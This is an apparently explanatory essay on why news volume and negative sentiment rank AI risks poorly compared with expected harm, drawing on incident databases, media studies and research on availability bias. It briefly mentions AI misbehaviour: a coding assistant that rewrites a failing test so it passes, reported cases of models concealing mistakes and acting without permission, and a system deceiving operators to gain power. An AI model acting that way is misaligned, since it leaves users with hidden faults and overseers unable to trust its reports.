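# Why negative sentiment is a poor proxy for hazard in AI risk prioritization

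## What hazard means and how attention and sentiment are turned into a ranking

Risk prioritization means deciding which dangers to address first when money, staff and time are too limited to address them all. Governments, companies and researchers now face that decision for artificial intelligence (AI). In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists and sorted them into seven domains, including discrimination, privacy, misinformation and AI system safety. They acknowledge that their catalogue gives no likelihood or severity for any risk, so anyone who wants to rank the risks has to find weights for them elsewhere.

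An analyst can rank AI risks by counting the articles, posts, recorded incidents or public comments about each one and putting the most discussed risk at the top. This produces an attention-weighted ranking. If the analyst also measures how negative the writing is and moves risks with more negative coverage up the list, the result is a sentiment-weighted ranking. Both methods use easily measured features of text as a proxy for how much harm each risk is likely to do, which is hard to measure.

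### Hazard, expected harm and exposure

Hazard is the danger something poses, whether or not anyone fears it or writes about it. We can measure it by expected harm, which is the probability of each possible harm multiplied by its severity, added up over all the possible outcomes. For example, a technology that each year has a 1% chance of killing 100 people and a 10% chance of killing five has an expected harm of 1.5 deaths a year. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), also treats risk as a function of probability and severity.

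Adding up harms is difficult because it requires a common unit. Perset and Aranda's inventory of harms runs from physical injury to lost reputation and violated rights, and they concede that some of these are hard to quantify. A single total therefore depends on an implicit judgement about how many privacy breaches equal a broken leg. People will dispute that judgement, but counting articles avoids the dispute only by leaving severity out of the total.

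Risk communication has long distinguished danger from people's reaction to it. In *Risk = Hazard + Outrage*, Sandman (1994) gave the two separate names, hazard and outrage, because they so often diverge. He put the correlation between public concern and actual harm at about 0.2, which means that concern accounts for about 4% of the variation in harm.

Expected harm also depends on exposure, meaning how many people, uses or decisions a harm could affect. Disaster planners think of exposure geographically, as the people, housing and other assets in hazard-prone areas (United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, *Exposure*, 2017). For AI, the nearest equivalent is use. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur, which might be a conversation with a chatbot or a mile driven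 by a driverless car. A flaw that hurts one user in a million would hurt about a thousand people in a product with a billion users, but probably no one in a product with a thousand.

Other fields use the word "hazard" differently, and two of those uses turn up constantly in writing on AI risk. Disaster planners apply it to a source of danger: UNDRR's *Hazard* covers any process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, damage or disruption. The OECD applies it to an occurrence. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, restate the organisation's paired definitions:

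- An **AI incident** is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. Four kinds of harm qualify: injury or damage to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and damage to property, to communities or to the natural environment.
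- An **AI hazard** is an occurrence of the same sort that has not led to harm but could plausibly lead to an AI incident, and so to any of those four kinds of harm. Near misses count.

The OECD thus uses "AI hazard" for individual items that can be counted, not for an amount of expected harm. The phrase "could plausibly" sets a threshold but assigns no probability. Perset and Aranda add a separate tier for serious AI hazards, which could lead to deaths or the breakdown of a community, but they assign no probability there either. The number of OECD AI hazards can therefore rise while expected harm falls.

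### From text to a score

These rankings draw on three kinds of text: news, social media and other opinion text, and public comments. News is the easiest to collect in bulk, and incident databases belong with it because most of their entries begin as press reports. The OECD's monitor finds incidents and hazards in news stories, and the OECD acknowledges in *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that these are probably only a subset of the world's total. Social media posts, reviews, forum threads and other opinion text record what people choose to say unprompted. Public comments are written submissions that government agencies invite before they finalize a rule or plan.

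An analyst can compute two scores from any of these. Volume is the number of items about a risk. The sentiment-weighted score is volume multiplied by mean negativity, where a program rates the tone of each item on a scale such as 0 (not negative) to 1 (wholly negative). This equals the sum of the items' negativity ratings, so a thousand articles rated 0.2 score higher than a hundred rated 1.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) ranks AI risks by how often they appear in the news. The researchers gathered English-language articles from outlets in 27 countries and used the language model GPT-4o to summarise every negative effect of AI that the articles described, which produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. They then compared how often six categories of risk appeared. Societal risks came first, and existential and environmental risks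 came last. They treat this prevalence as the media's "prioritization" of risks and suggest that safety experts and regulators could use it to decide which evaluations to put first. They want it to supplement expert assessment, which they consider too narrow and too dominated by rich countries, and they acknowledge that news has its own biases about what to cover.

A companion study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), found those biases in the United States. Right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use of AI, while left-leaning outlets wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental harm. The country's hazards were the same for both groups, so at least one group gave the most space to something other than the largest hazard.

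A volume measure can also miss a risk altogether. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, used a statistical model to find 18 recurring themes in 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles that contained both an AI term and a risk term. Shen kept the 14 themes with clear AI-risk content and matched them by their wording to the seven domains of the AI Risk Repository. Three domains received a weight of exactly zero, including AI system safety, failures and limitations, which contains alignment failure.

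An alignment failure occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. For example, a coding assistant told to make a failing test pass might rewrite the test instead of fixing the fault in the program. The user sees the test pass and learns of the fault later, if at all.

Shen wanted to explain share prices and did not present the weights as a ranking of danger. Shen matched broad themes to domains, and the safety domain received zero weight because no retained theme resembled it closely enough, even though the sample included a headline about a "Godfather of AI" worried about human extinction. The peaks in the misinformation series came mainly from coverage of the EU AI Act, American executive orders and companies' voluntary commitments, so the series rose when governments acted, whether or not misinformation was increasing.

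### When article volume tracks expected harm

For a harm that happens repeatedly, the year's article count breaks down as follows:

volume = events × reporting propensity × articles per reported event

Reporting propensity is the chance that someone notices a harmful event, attributes it to AI and publishes it. The number of events is exposure multiplied by the frequency of harm per unit of exposure. Mengesha and colleagues make the same separation for incident counts. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) do too in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, and conclude that incident databases cannot measure risk without data on how widely the systems are used and how often incidents are reported. Counting articles instead of incidents also brings in the last factor.

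Expected harm for the same risk has a simpler form:

expected harm = events × average severity

Dividing one by the other removes the events:

volume ÷ expected harm = (reporting propensity × articles per reported event) ÷ average severity

The right-hand side is the number of articles per unit of harm. If it is the same for every risk, the two rankings agree. This can happen when reporting propensity, articles per event and severity are all roughly equal across risks, so that the number of events determines both rankings. It can also happen when coverage rises in proportion to severity, so that an event ten times as bad gets ten times as many articles. Outside those conditions, agreement is partly luck, though small departures from them do not change the order. If one risk has ten times the expected harm of another, article volume still ranks the pair correctly unless the lesser risk gets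 more than ten times as many articles per unit of harm.

The number of articles per reported event seems to vary modestly, at least among incidents that reach a database. In Abraham and colleagues' data from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press-reported cases, 75 self-driving-car incidents had 565 reports (about 7.5 each) and 296 deepfake incidents had 1,114 (about 3.8 each). The average for the whole database was 4.4.

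Reporting propensity varies far more. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in 2024, American users had 2.4 million chatbot conversations in which the user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the system encouraged the idea or failed to discourage it. They started from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, scaled it to the estimated American users of all chatbots, and applied rough rates of bad responses. This assumes that other companies' users and products behave like OpenAI's, so the estimate could be far from the true number. The AI Incident Database held two matching entries for that year, both suicides. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, the database recorded fewer than one in 100,000 such conversations.

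The proxy has some merit here, because reporters picked out the conversations that ended in death, and the formula needs that selection by severity. But it leaves out the combined harm of the millions of conversations that did less harm, or whose harm nobody traced. The same case shows how exposure makes raw counts misleading. Between 2024 and 2025, the estimated number of harmful conversations rose about 1.7 times, while the number of conversations on the subject tripled, from 4 million to 12 million. Total harm therefore rose, but the average conversation became safer. Matching database entries rose sixfold, from two to twelve, which fits neither trend.

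The likelihood that an incident is reported also changes over time and differs between companies. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, more incidents enter the AI Incident Database when AI is a popular subject, and fewer enter as the systems become routine and a single failure stops being news. The proposal judges that the second effect is probably stronger. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a comparison of 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, adds that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies.

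Reporting on self-driving car collisions can be checked directly, because California requires companies testing the cars to report every collision. Abraham and colleagues compared those filings with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025 and found a correlation of 0.123 between the monthly counts. If reporters picked up a fixed share of collisions, the two counts should rise and fall together. But the low correlation is limited evidence that the share varied, because the database recorded only zero to four incidents a month, and numbers that small would fluctuate by chance even if the share were fixed.

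Multiplying by negativity adds another factor to the numerator. This would help if tone rose with severity, but even a perfectly accurate tone score has too narrow a range to reflect how much severity varies. Mean negativity might be 0.2 for one subject and 0.6 for another, a threefold difference, while the severity of AI harms ranges from a small billing error to mass death.

### An invented example

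The following figures are invented. Risk A is a vivid harm, such as a crash that is reported on the evening news. Risk B is a diffuse harm, such as a scoring error that slightly harms each of many applicants. Risk C is a catastrophe that has not happened.

| | Risk A (vivid) | Risk B (diffuse) | Risk C (catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 50 events a year | 10,000 cases a year | 0.1% chance a year |
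| Severity, in units of harm | 1 per event | 0.05 per case | 1,000,000 |
| **Expected harm per year** | **50** | **500** | **1,000** |
| Coverage | 40 articles per event | 0.01 articles per case | 300 speculative articles |
| **Volume** | **2,000** | **100** | **300** |
| Mean negativity | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **Sentiment-weighted score** | **1,200** | **30** | **60** |

The order is C, B, A by expected harm and A, C, B by volume. Weighting by sentiment does not change the volume order, so both proxies rank A first even though it has the lowest expected harm.

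The coverage figures for A and B combine how likely an event is to be reported with how many articles each reported event gets. Forty articles per event could mean that the press reports 40 of the 50 events and publishes 50 articles on each. A hundredth of an article per case could mean that the press reports 25 of the 10,000 cases, with four articles on each. Risk B has ten times A's expected harm, but A gets 40 articles per unit of harm and B gets 0.2. That 200-fold difference in coverage outweighs the tenfold difference in harm, so A gets 20 times as many articles as B. Negativity then doubles A's lead over B to 40 times and triples its lead over C, from just under seven times to 20.

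If coverage had been proportional to severity, the ranking would have been correct. At 40 articles per unit of expected harm, B would have had 20,000 articles and C 40,000, compared with A's 2,000.

Risk C has had no events, so the formula (events × reporting propensity × articles per reported event) gives zero articles. Its 300 articles are speculation, which has to be added as a separate term. Nothing ties the size of that term to the probability or severity of the catastrophe.

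The same absence of events makes C's expected harm the least certain number in the table. It depends on the 0.1% probability, which someone has to estimate without past events to count, and that estimate may be badly wrong. If the true chance were one in 20,000 a year, C's expected harm would be 50, the same as A's, and B's would be the largest of the three.

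## Which harms reach the news and the incident databases

Only some harmful events reach a newspaper, and the share varies greatly by type of harm. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into an incident database as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. The first four determine reporting propensity, or how likely a harm is to become public, and the last two determine whether a database takes up the report.

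### The six filters

A harm can reach the news or an incident database only if someone notices it. When a driverless car kills a pedestrian, there are usually witnesses, and a regulator may investigate. It is harder to notice that a credit-scoring program marks down everyone in certain postcodes. Each applicant gets one refusal that looks like any other, and only somebody comparing thousands of decisions could find the pattern. Mengesha and colleagues use this case to illustrate the harms that databases are likely to miss. In their version, no journalist reports it, and the system eventually goes out of use without anyone having identified the problem.

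Whoever notices the harm must then connect it with AI. In December 2026, bank staff and police in Taiwan stopped an 81-year-old man from sending money to a romance scammer and recognised the scammer's photographs as AI-generated. The case is therefore listed publicly in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). If they had thought the photographs were real, they would have treated the case as an ordinary attempted fraud.

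*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that the developer is unknown in more than a third of the incidents added to the AI Incident Database since 2023. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that when a scam spreads on Facebook or Instagram, the reports implicate Meta, which owns both, but leave out the tool that made the fake content.

The harm also has to leave a lasting record. A text conversation with a chatbot leaves a transcript that a relative or a court can read months later. If someone takes bad medical advice from a voice assistant that stores nothing, the only evidence of what it said is that person's memory.

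Many records never leave the organisation that holds them. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of its models misbehaving during training or evaluation, including attempts to conceal mistakes and to act without permission (Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). Less than two weeks later, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. Many of these may have been harmless, but outsiders cannot check, and databases cannot record them individually, while the details stay inside the companies.

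The law does little to make more incidents public. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act makes companies report serious incidents to authorities but does not require the authorities to publish the reports. California's law on frontier AI does not require public disclosure either, and it covers only a handful of developers and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control.

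A harm reported in the news still has to be added to an incident database. The AI Incident Database relies on people to send in articles. By mid-2026, 123 named contributors had sent 84% of its 5,866 submissions, mostly stories they happened to read. One editor's research can therefore change the totals. After reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo, for example, an editor went back through the local press and added a cluster of cases. Identical cases in a country whose newspapers no contributor reads would not be recorded. The AI Incident Database (2026) warns in its roundup for May to July that such clusters partly reflect what its editors researched and do not measure how often harm occurred.

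Many scams impersonate a person or institution that local people trust, which is one reason the AI Incident Database (2026) gives for seeking out non-English reporting in its February to April roundup.

The last filter is the database's own definition of an incident. A wrongful arrest after a faulty face-recognition match fits easily because it has a date, a place and a victim. If doctors who rely on diagnostic software slowly became worse at reading scans, patients might be harmed, but an editor would have no discrete event to record.

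Small differences at each filter produce a large difference at the end because the chances multiply. A harm with a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters has a 53% chance of reaching the database, while one with a 60% chance at each has less than a 5% chance. If both harms happened equally often, the first would get about 11 times as many entries, though no single filter would look badly biased.

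Mengesha and colleagues expect the harms most likely to be reported to be sudden, dramatic and obviously caused by AI, with individual, English-speaking victims who have the means to complain. They expect slow, diffuse harms to poorer or more remote people to be reported least. They still think the databases can provide lower bounds, because under-reporting is so heavy that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably understates most harms. That is a fair reason to use the counts to show that a harm exists, but not to rank harms, because the gap between the count and the true number differs from harm to harm.

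### How the OECD's monitor labels an event

The OECD's monitor uses software where the AI Incident Database uses contributors and editors. Since November 2024, as the OECD explains in its account of the method, an entry has come about in five steps:

1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor takes only events tagged with AI terms such as "machine learning" or "facial recognition", about 1,000 a day.
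2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to harm from AI. A larger model, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into OECD AI incidents, OECD AI hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models then classify each article in the event from its own text, and the event takes the most common label. If two of three articles describe only a possible harm, a supposed incident becomes an OECD AI hazard. If no article describes either, the event drops out.
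4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title, the summary and details such as the type of harm, its severity and the country. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen by the outlets' standing in their own countries.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries most resemble the new one, and o3-mini decides whether any of them belongs with it. If none does, the monitor gains an entry.

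The OECD's monitor collects articles about an event for four days. The OECD acknowledges that a later article will probably be recorded as a separate event. This is a serious weakness for harms that stay in the news for years, since a death can lead to a lawsuit a year later, a settlement the year after that, and feature articles in between. Mengesha and colleagues found many more duplicates in the monitor than in the AI Incident Database, which they attribute to how the monitor gathers its material.

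The OECD defines an AI hazard broadly, as an event that could plausibly lead to harm. Early in December 2026, its monitor listed a warning from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, that unregulated AI could cause human extinction. It also listed a $10 million programme by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance to protect the industry against AI-assisted codebreaking. The opinion and the precaution each added one to the total. A ranking based on these entries would move a risk up when someone took steps to reduce it.

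Entries also represent very different amounts of harm. One entry covers a single South Korean student who cheated in exams with a hidden camera and an AI system. Another, the OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025), covers growth of nearly 900% in the volume of deepfakes (convincing fake images, voices and video). The software records a severity for each entry, but simply counting entries discards this information.

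The number of deepfakes can far exceed the number of entries in an incident database. Booth cites an estimate that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour at the start of 2026. At that rate, Grok would make more images in about three hours than the OECD's monitor has entries for all AI harms.

### Rising and falling themes

The OECD gives two figures for how many entries the monitor adds each day, about 10 and about 30, and both seem to have been right at different times. In 2025 the monitor added about 330 a month, or 11 a day, according to *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 entries in mid-2026 (9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards), and the total had grown to about 19,672 by early December, an increase of nearly 30 a day.

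This could have happened without harm from AI tripling. AI news has also grown, and the OECD notes on the monitor's front page that incidents have fallen as a share of it. The OECD used older machine-learning methods to label events from before November 2024 and is now relabelling them, which may also have changed the total. Until it finishes, any comparison across that date will partly reflect the difference between the old and new classifiers.

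The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Some shares rose, some came and went, and some declined.

Using shares is sensible because it removes the general growth in AI news, but a theme's share can fall even as the press reports more cases. A theme with 20% of 330 monthly entries has 66. If its share halves while the monthly total rises to 900, it has 90. Neither the share nor the count shows whether the underlying harm went up or down.

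Booth reports that incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 exceeded the 2024 total. Reports of malicious use grew most, about eightfold since 2022. Since 2023, deepfake video has produced more incidents than self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025.

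Atherton attributes part of the overall rise to closer media scrutiny. The breakdown by type also depends on a language model that sorts the incidents, and its makers have not fully validated it. The fall in discrimination reports is especially hard to interpret, because companies may have made their systems fairer or reporters may have moved on to deepfakes. Simon Mylius, who helped build the sorting tool, warned Booth that privacy loss, misinformation and the erosion of rights look minor in any one incident but add up to significant harm. Counting incidents is a poor way to measure such harms.

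### What newspapers write about AI risk

Incident databases are meant to record only events, while news coverage also includes forecasts, opinion and politics. The two studies by Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos give the most detailed picture of how news coverage divides among risks.

The smaller study covers the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Allaham and colleagues searched an index of online news for 40 AI-related terms between January 2022 and October 2024. They found 178,172 links to recognised English-language outlets but could retrieve only 31,252 of the articles, mainly because of missing pages and paywalls. They then used GPT-4o to pick out the articles that described an effect of AI and summarise the negative effects in each, which produced 36,793 summaries from 12,385 articles.

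GPT-4o also sorted each summary into one of the seven domains of the AI Risk Repository. Its classifications were fairly reliable, with an F1 score of 0.90 on 300 summaries that the researchers had labelled by hand. F1 measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false ones. The shares below add up to more than 100% because an article can describe several harms. The first column pools the article counts of all six countries.

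| Risk domain | All articles | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36.1% | 25.1% (Israel) | 44.6% (South Africa) |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 33.1% | 31.1% (United States) | 38.6% (Australia) |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.1% | 15.5% (India) | 25.9% (Israel) |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 19.1% | 14.4% (Australia) | 21.4% (Israel) |
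| Misinformation | 19.0% | 15.4% (Israel) | 21.9% (Australia) |
| Privacy and security | 14.9% | 14.4% (United States) | 18.8% (Israel) |
| Human-computer interaction | 9.3% | 6.4% (Israel) | 10.8% (United Kingdom) |

Socioeconomic and environmental harm ranks first overall, but that result depends on the American press, which supplied 64% of the articles. Misuse ranked first in the United Kingdom, India, Australia and Israel, four of the six countries. If each country counted equally, misuse would rank first overall, with an average share of 35.0% against 34.6% for socioeconomic and environmental harm. An analyst could change the top risk in an attention-weighted ranking by giving American newspapers a different weight, without any new evidence about either danger.

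A study's choice of categories affects its results as much as its choice of countries. Allaham and colleagues counted environmental harm separately in their 27-country study, and it ranked last, appearing in only 1.86% of articles. The other study included it in its leading category. In the 27-country study, societal risks appeared in 50.6% of articles, legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%, cognitive risks such as over-reliance in 14.2%, content safety risks in 8.29% and existential risks in 7.24%. Economic harm alone accounted for half of the societal share, appearing in a quarter of all articles.

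The researchers started with twelve categories, but the language model did much worse on these than on those six, with an F1 score of 0.60. They therefore kept only the categories in which it found at least 70% of the cases they had identified by hand. One of the six they dropped was system and operational risk, which covers poor performance, safety failures and disrupted services. Dropping it was reasonable for a study of news coverage, but anyone who used the results to rank AI risks would leave out system failures only because a language model had trouble recognising them.

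The six-country study treats system safety as one broad domain, which received 19% of the coverage. This domain includes alignment failures, dangerous capabilities, unreliable performance, opaque decisions and the welfare of AI systems themselves, so it groups a chatbot that gets its facts wrong with a system that deceives its operators to gain power. The 19% is therefore only an upper limit on the share for alignment failures. The 7.24% for existential risks in the larger study gives a rough idea of how much smaller the true share may be, since that category includes misaligned AI, but it also includes war and other routes to catastrophe.

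American outlets also covered different dangers under the label "system safety", depending on their politics. Left-leaning outlets concentrated on systems that work badly, such as a ChatGPT whose safeguards users can easily break, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about extinction and loss of control over civilisation. Even if both groups had given system safety the same share of their coverage, that would not have shown equal concern about the same danger.

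The two groups also covered the domains at different rates. Malicious use appeared in 43.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles and 36.2% of left-leaning outlets' articles, discrimination and toxicity in 36.1% and 24.9%, and socioeconomic and environmental harm in 25.7% and 36.7%.

Right-leaning outlets covered discrimination more than left-leaning ones, and the stories they chose help explain why. They objected that Google's Gemini had shown America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT favoured the left. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when a face-recognition tool wrongly matched her to a carjacking. An article count combines all of these stories under discrimination. In the 27-country study, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential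 risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8% of articles) and environmental risk much less often (0.7% against 2.4%).

Both samples contain only free English-language articles, which limits how well these shares represent the press in general. Israel and South Africa contributed only 266 and 206 articles to the smaller study, so chance may partly explain why they have the highest or lowest values in several rows of the table.

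A sentiment-weighted ranking depends on how stories are worded, and publishers have a commercial reason to word them negatively. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023) analysed thousands of experiments in which the website Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. The data covered about 105,000 headline versions and 5.7 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it.

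The competing headlines led to the same story, so the difference in clicks came from the wording, not the seriousness of the event. The effect is small, about two extra clicks for every hundred, and Upworthy was a single site with an unusually emotional style. But an editor who tests headlines all year could still gradually choose more negative ones, which would raise a subject's negative sentiment score with no change in the harm.

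### Counting self-harm conversations

Human-computer interaction, the domain with the least coverage, includes over-reliance on AI and unsafe use of it. The conversations about suicide and self-harm that Mengesha and colleagues estimated would mostly fall in this domain. The OECD's monitor shows a very different pattern for the same harm.

| Measure (United States) | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
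| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Individual cases among those entries | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Harms in those cases | 1 | 4 | 4 times |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Share of those with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | down 44% |

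Most of the almost tenfold growth in the monitor's entries came from duplicates and general stories about chatbots and suicide. After the researchers removed these, one individual case remained in 2024 and three in 2025, too few to support any trend in the problem itself.

General stories distorted the counts from the AI Incident Database even more. The researchers had a language model estimate how many separate harms each entry described. The total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, one on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking and one on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. OpenAI's publication of a statistic therefore looked like a sudden rise in harm.

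To produce the estimates in the lower half of the table, the researchers started with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, which grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. They took 18% of these as American, then divided by ChatGPT's share of visits to AI websites to include other chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly American users at the start and 243 million at the end. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a conversation about suicide or self-harm each week. Finally, they applied rates of undesired responses derived from OpenAI's tests: about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

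Each step of the estimate rests on an assumption. OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in October 2025, and the researchers applied it to every month of 2024 and 2025. They also could not check it against other companies' users. As of May 2026, Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot. The missing data matters more for 2025 than for 2024 because ChatGPT's share of users was falling.

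The rates of undesired responses are the most doubtful figures. OpenAI measured them on conversations it called challenging, and chatbots probably do better in ordinary ones, so 2.4 million and 4 million may both be too high. Mengesha and colleagues also had to work partly from charts and relative percentages, and they assumed everyone used the default model. They trust the trend more than the totals because, if the resulting errors are about the same size in both years, they cancel when one year's total is divided by the other's.

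Their own check suggests moderate confidence. They allowed each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then drew many random values within roughly those ranges. In 58.6% of the draws, exposure rose while harm per conversation fell. In 9.8%, harm per conversation rose and exposure did not fall. The other 31.6% showed no clear trend.

The researchers did not estimate how many people hurt themselves after a harmful response. They also gave every conversation the same weight, although most of the best-known deaths involve teenagers. Many teenagers use chatbots that play a character and tend to agree with the user. The average could therefore fall even as things get worse for the people most at risk.

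Annual totals hide how much the estimated harm changed from month to month. The same inputs give about 135,000 harmful conversations for January 2024 (34 million users × 0.15% per week × about 4.4 weeks × a 60% rate of harmful responses). The monthly estimate rose to roughly 600,000 in July 2025, then fell to about 129,000 in December 2025. By then there were seven times as many users as in January 2024, but the rate of harmful responses had dropped to 8%. On these assumptions, harm fell steeply in the second half of 2025, a year for which the monitor has 77 entries, many of them about lawsuits over earlier deaths.

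## How easily remembered events distort judgments of frequency

Few people who write about AI risks have counted harmful events, so they have to judge how common each kind is. An easy way to do that is to see how readily examples come to mind. In *Availability*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named this shortcut the availability heuristic. It often works, because people usually remember frequent things more easily than rare ones. It goes wrong when something other than frequency, such as fame or drama, makes examples memorable.

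Tversky and Kahneman played listeners recordings of 39 names. Each recording had the names of 19 very famous people of one sex, such as Richard Nixon, and 20 less famous people of the other, such as Lana Turner. Listeners asked to recall the names remembered an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. Another 99 listeners judged whether the recording had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. They had just heard the complete list, so the mistake arose in memory. People could therefore misjudge how often events happen even if news coverage were perfectly balanced.

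In another experiment, 105 of 152 people thought that most of the letters K, L, N, R and V appear more often at the start of English words than in third place. All five are more common in third place, but people find it easier to search their memory for words by first letter. Carelessness does not seem to explain such errors, since paying people for accuracy in a version of this test made no difference.

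### Estimating causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked 74 students to estimate how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. These estimates could be checked against official statistics. To give the students a sense of scale, they told one group that road accidents killed 50,000 people a year and the other that electrocution killed 1,000. The table gives average estimates for eight causes, using geometric means to limit the effect of a few huge answers.

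| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Estimate (group told about road deaths) | Estimate (group told about electrocutions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Accidental falls | 17,425 | 2,585 | 2,768 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

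These answers contain two separate errors. The first, which Lichtenstein and colleagues called the primary bias, is that people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. The group told about road deaths put botulism at nearly 200 times its true figure and heart disease at less than 1/28 of its true figure. On average, the group overestimated causes that kill fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated those that kill more.

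The secondary bias is that people give different estimates for causes of death that kill similar numbers. Homicide and accidental falls killed almost the same number of people, but one group's estimate for homicide was more than three times its estimate for falls, and the other group's was a third higher. Diabetes killed twice as many people as homicide, yet both groups thought homicide killed 3.5 to 4 times as many as diabetes. The researchers noticed that people tended to rate sensational causes, such as floods and homicide, too high for their frequency, and quiet ones, such as asthma and diabetes, too low.

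Both groups underestimated homicide, so people can underestimate a danger and still rank it too high. For a ranking, the secondary bias is more serious than the primary bias because it can reverse the order of two causes. The primary bias compresses the range of estimates, but a more common cause still ranks above a rarer one.

The researchers showed 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, 106 pairs of causes of death and asked which cause in each pair killed more people. Both groups sometimes reversed the order. For example, strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. Overall, though, the students chose correctly 71% of the time and the League members 77%, and both groups usually got the order right when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other.

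Warning people about the bias did not help. The researchers showed a new group of students some of the worst earlier answers, explained how publicity and vividness could have caused the errors, and asked for better answers. These students improved on the earlier answers 53.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for students who got no explanation. An analyst who knows that vivid events mislead people may therefore still be misled by them.

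### How much of the error is regression

Much of the primary bias may come from random error in people's estimates and have little to do with memory. *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005) discusses this criticism by the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Fiedler. The criticism relies on regression toward the mean, in which items that are extreme on one measure tend to be less extreme on another when the two correlate imperfectly.

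Suppose actual and estimated deaths are equally spread out when counted in powers of ten, and their correlation is 0.8. A cause that kills 100 times as many people as a typical cause is two powers of ten above it. Its expected estimate is then 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 powers of ten above the typical estimate, or about 40 times as high, so people seem to underestimate common causes. But if people estimate that a cause kills 100 times as many as a typical one, the same calculation gives an expected toll only about 40 times the typical toll, so people seem to overestimate the causes they consider common.

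Hertwig and colleagues had 45 students in Berlin estimate German deaths from the same 41 causes. The same answers showed the primary bias when the researchers predicted the estimates from the actual figures, and the opposite bias when they predicted the actual figures from the estimates. The two curves were not quite mirror images, so random error may not fully explain the results. The researchers suggest that people may also avoid writing very large numbers.

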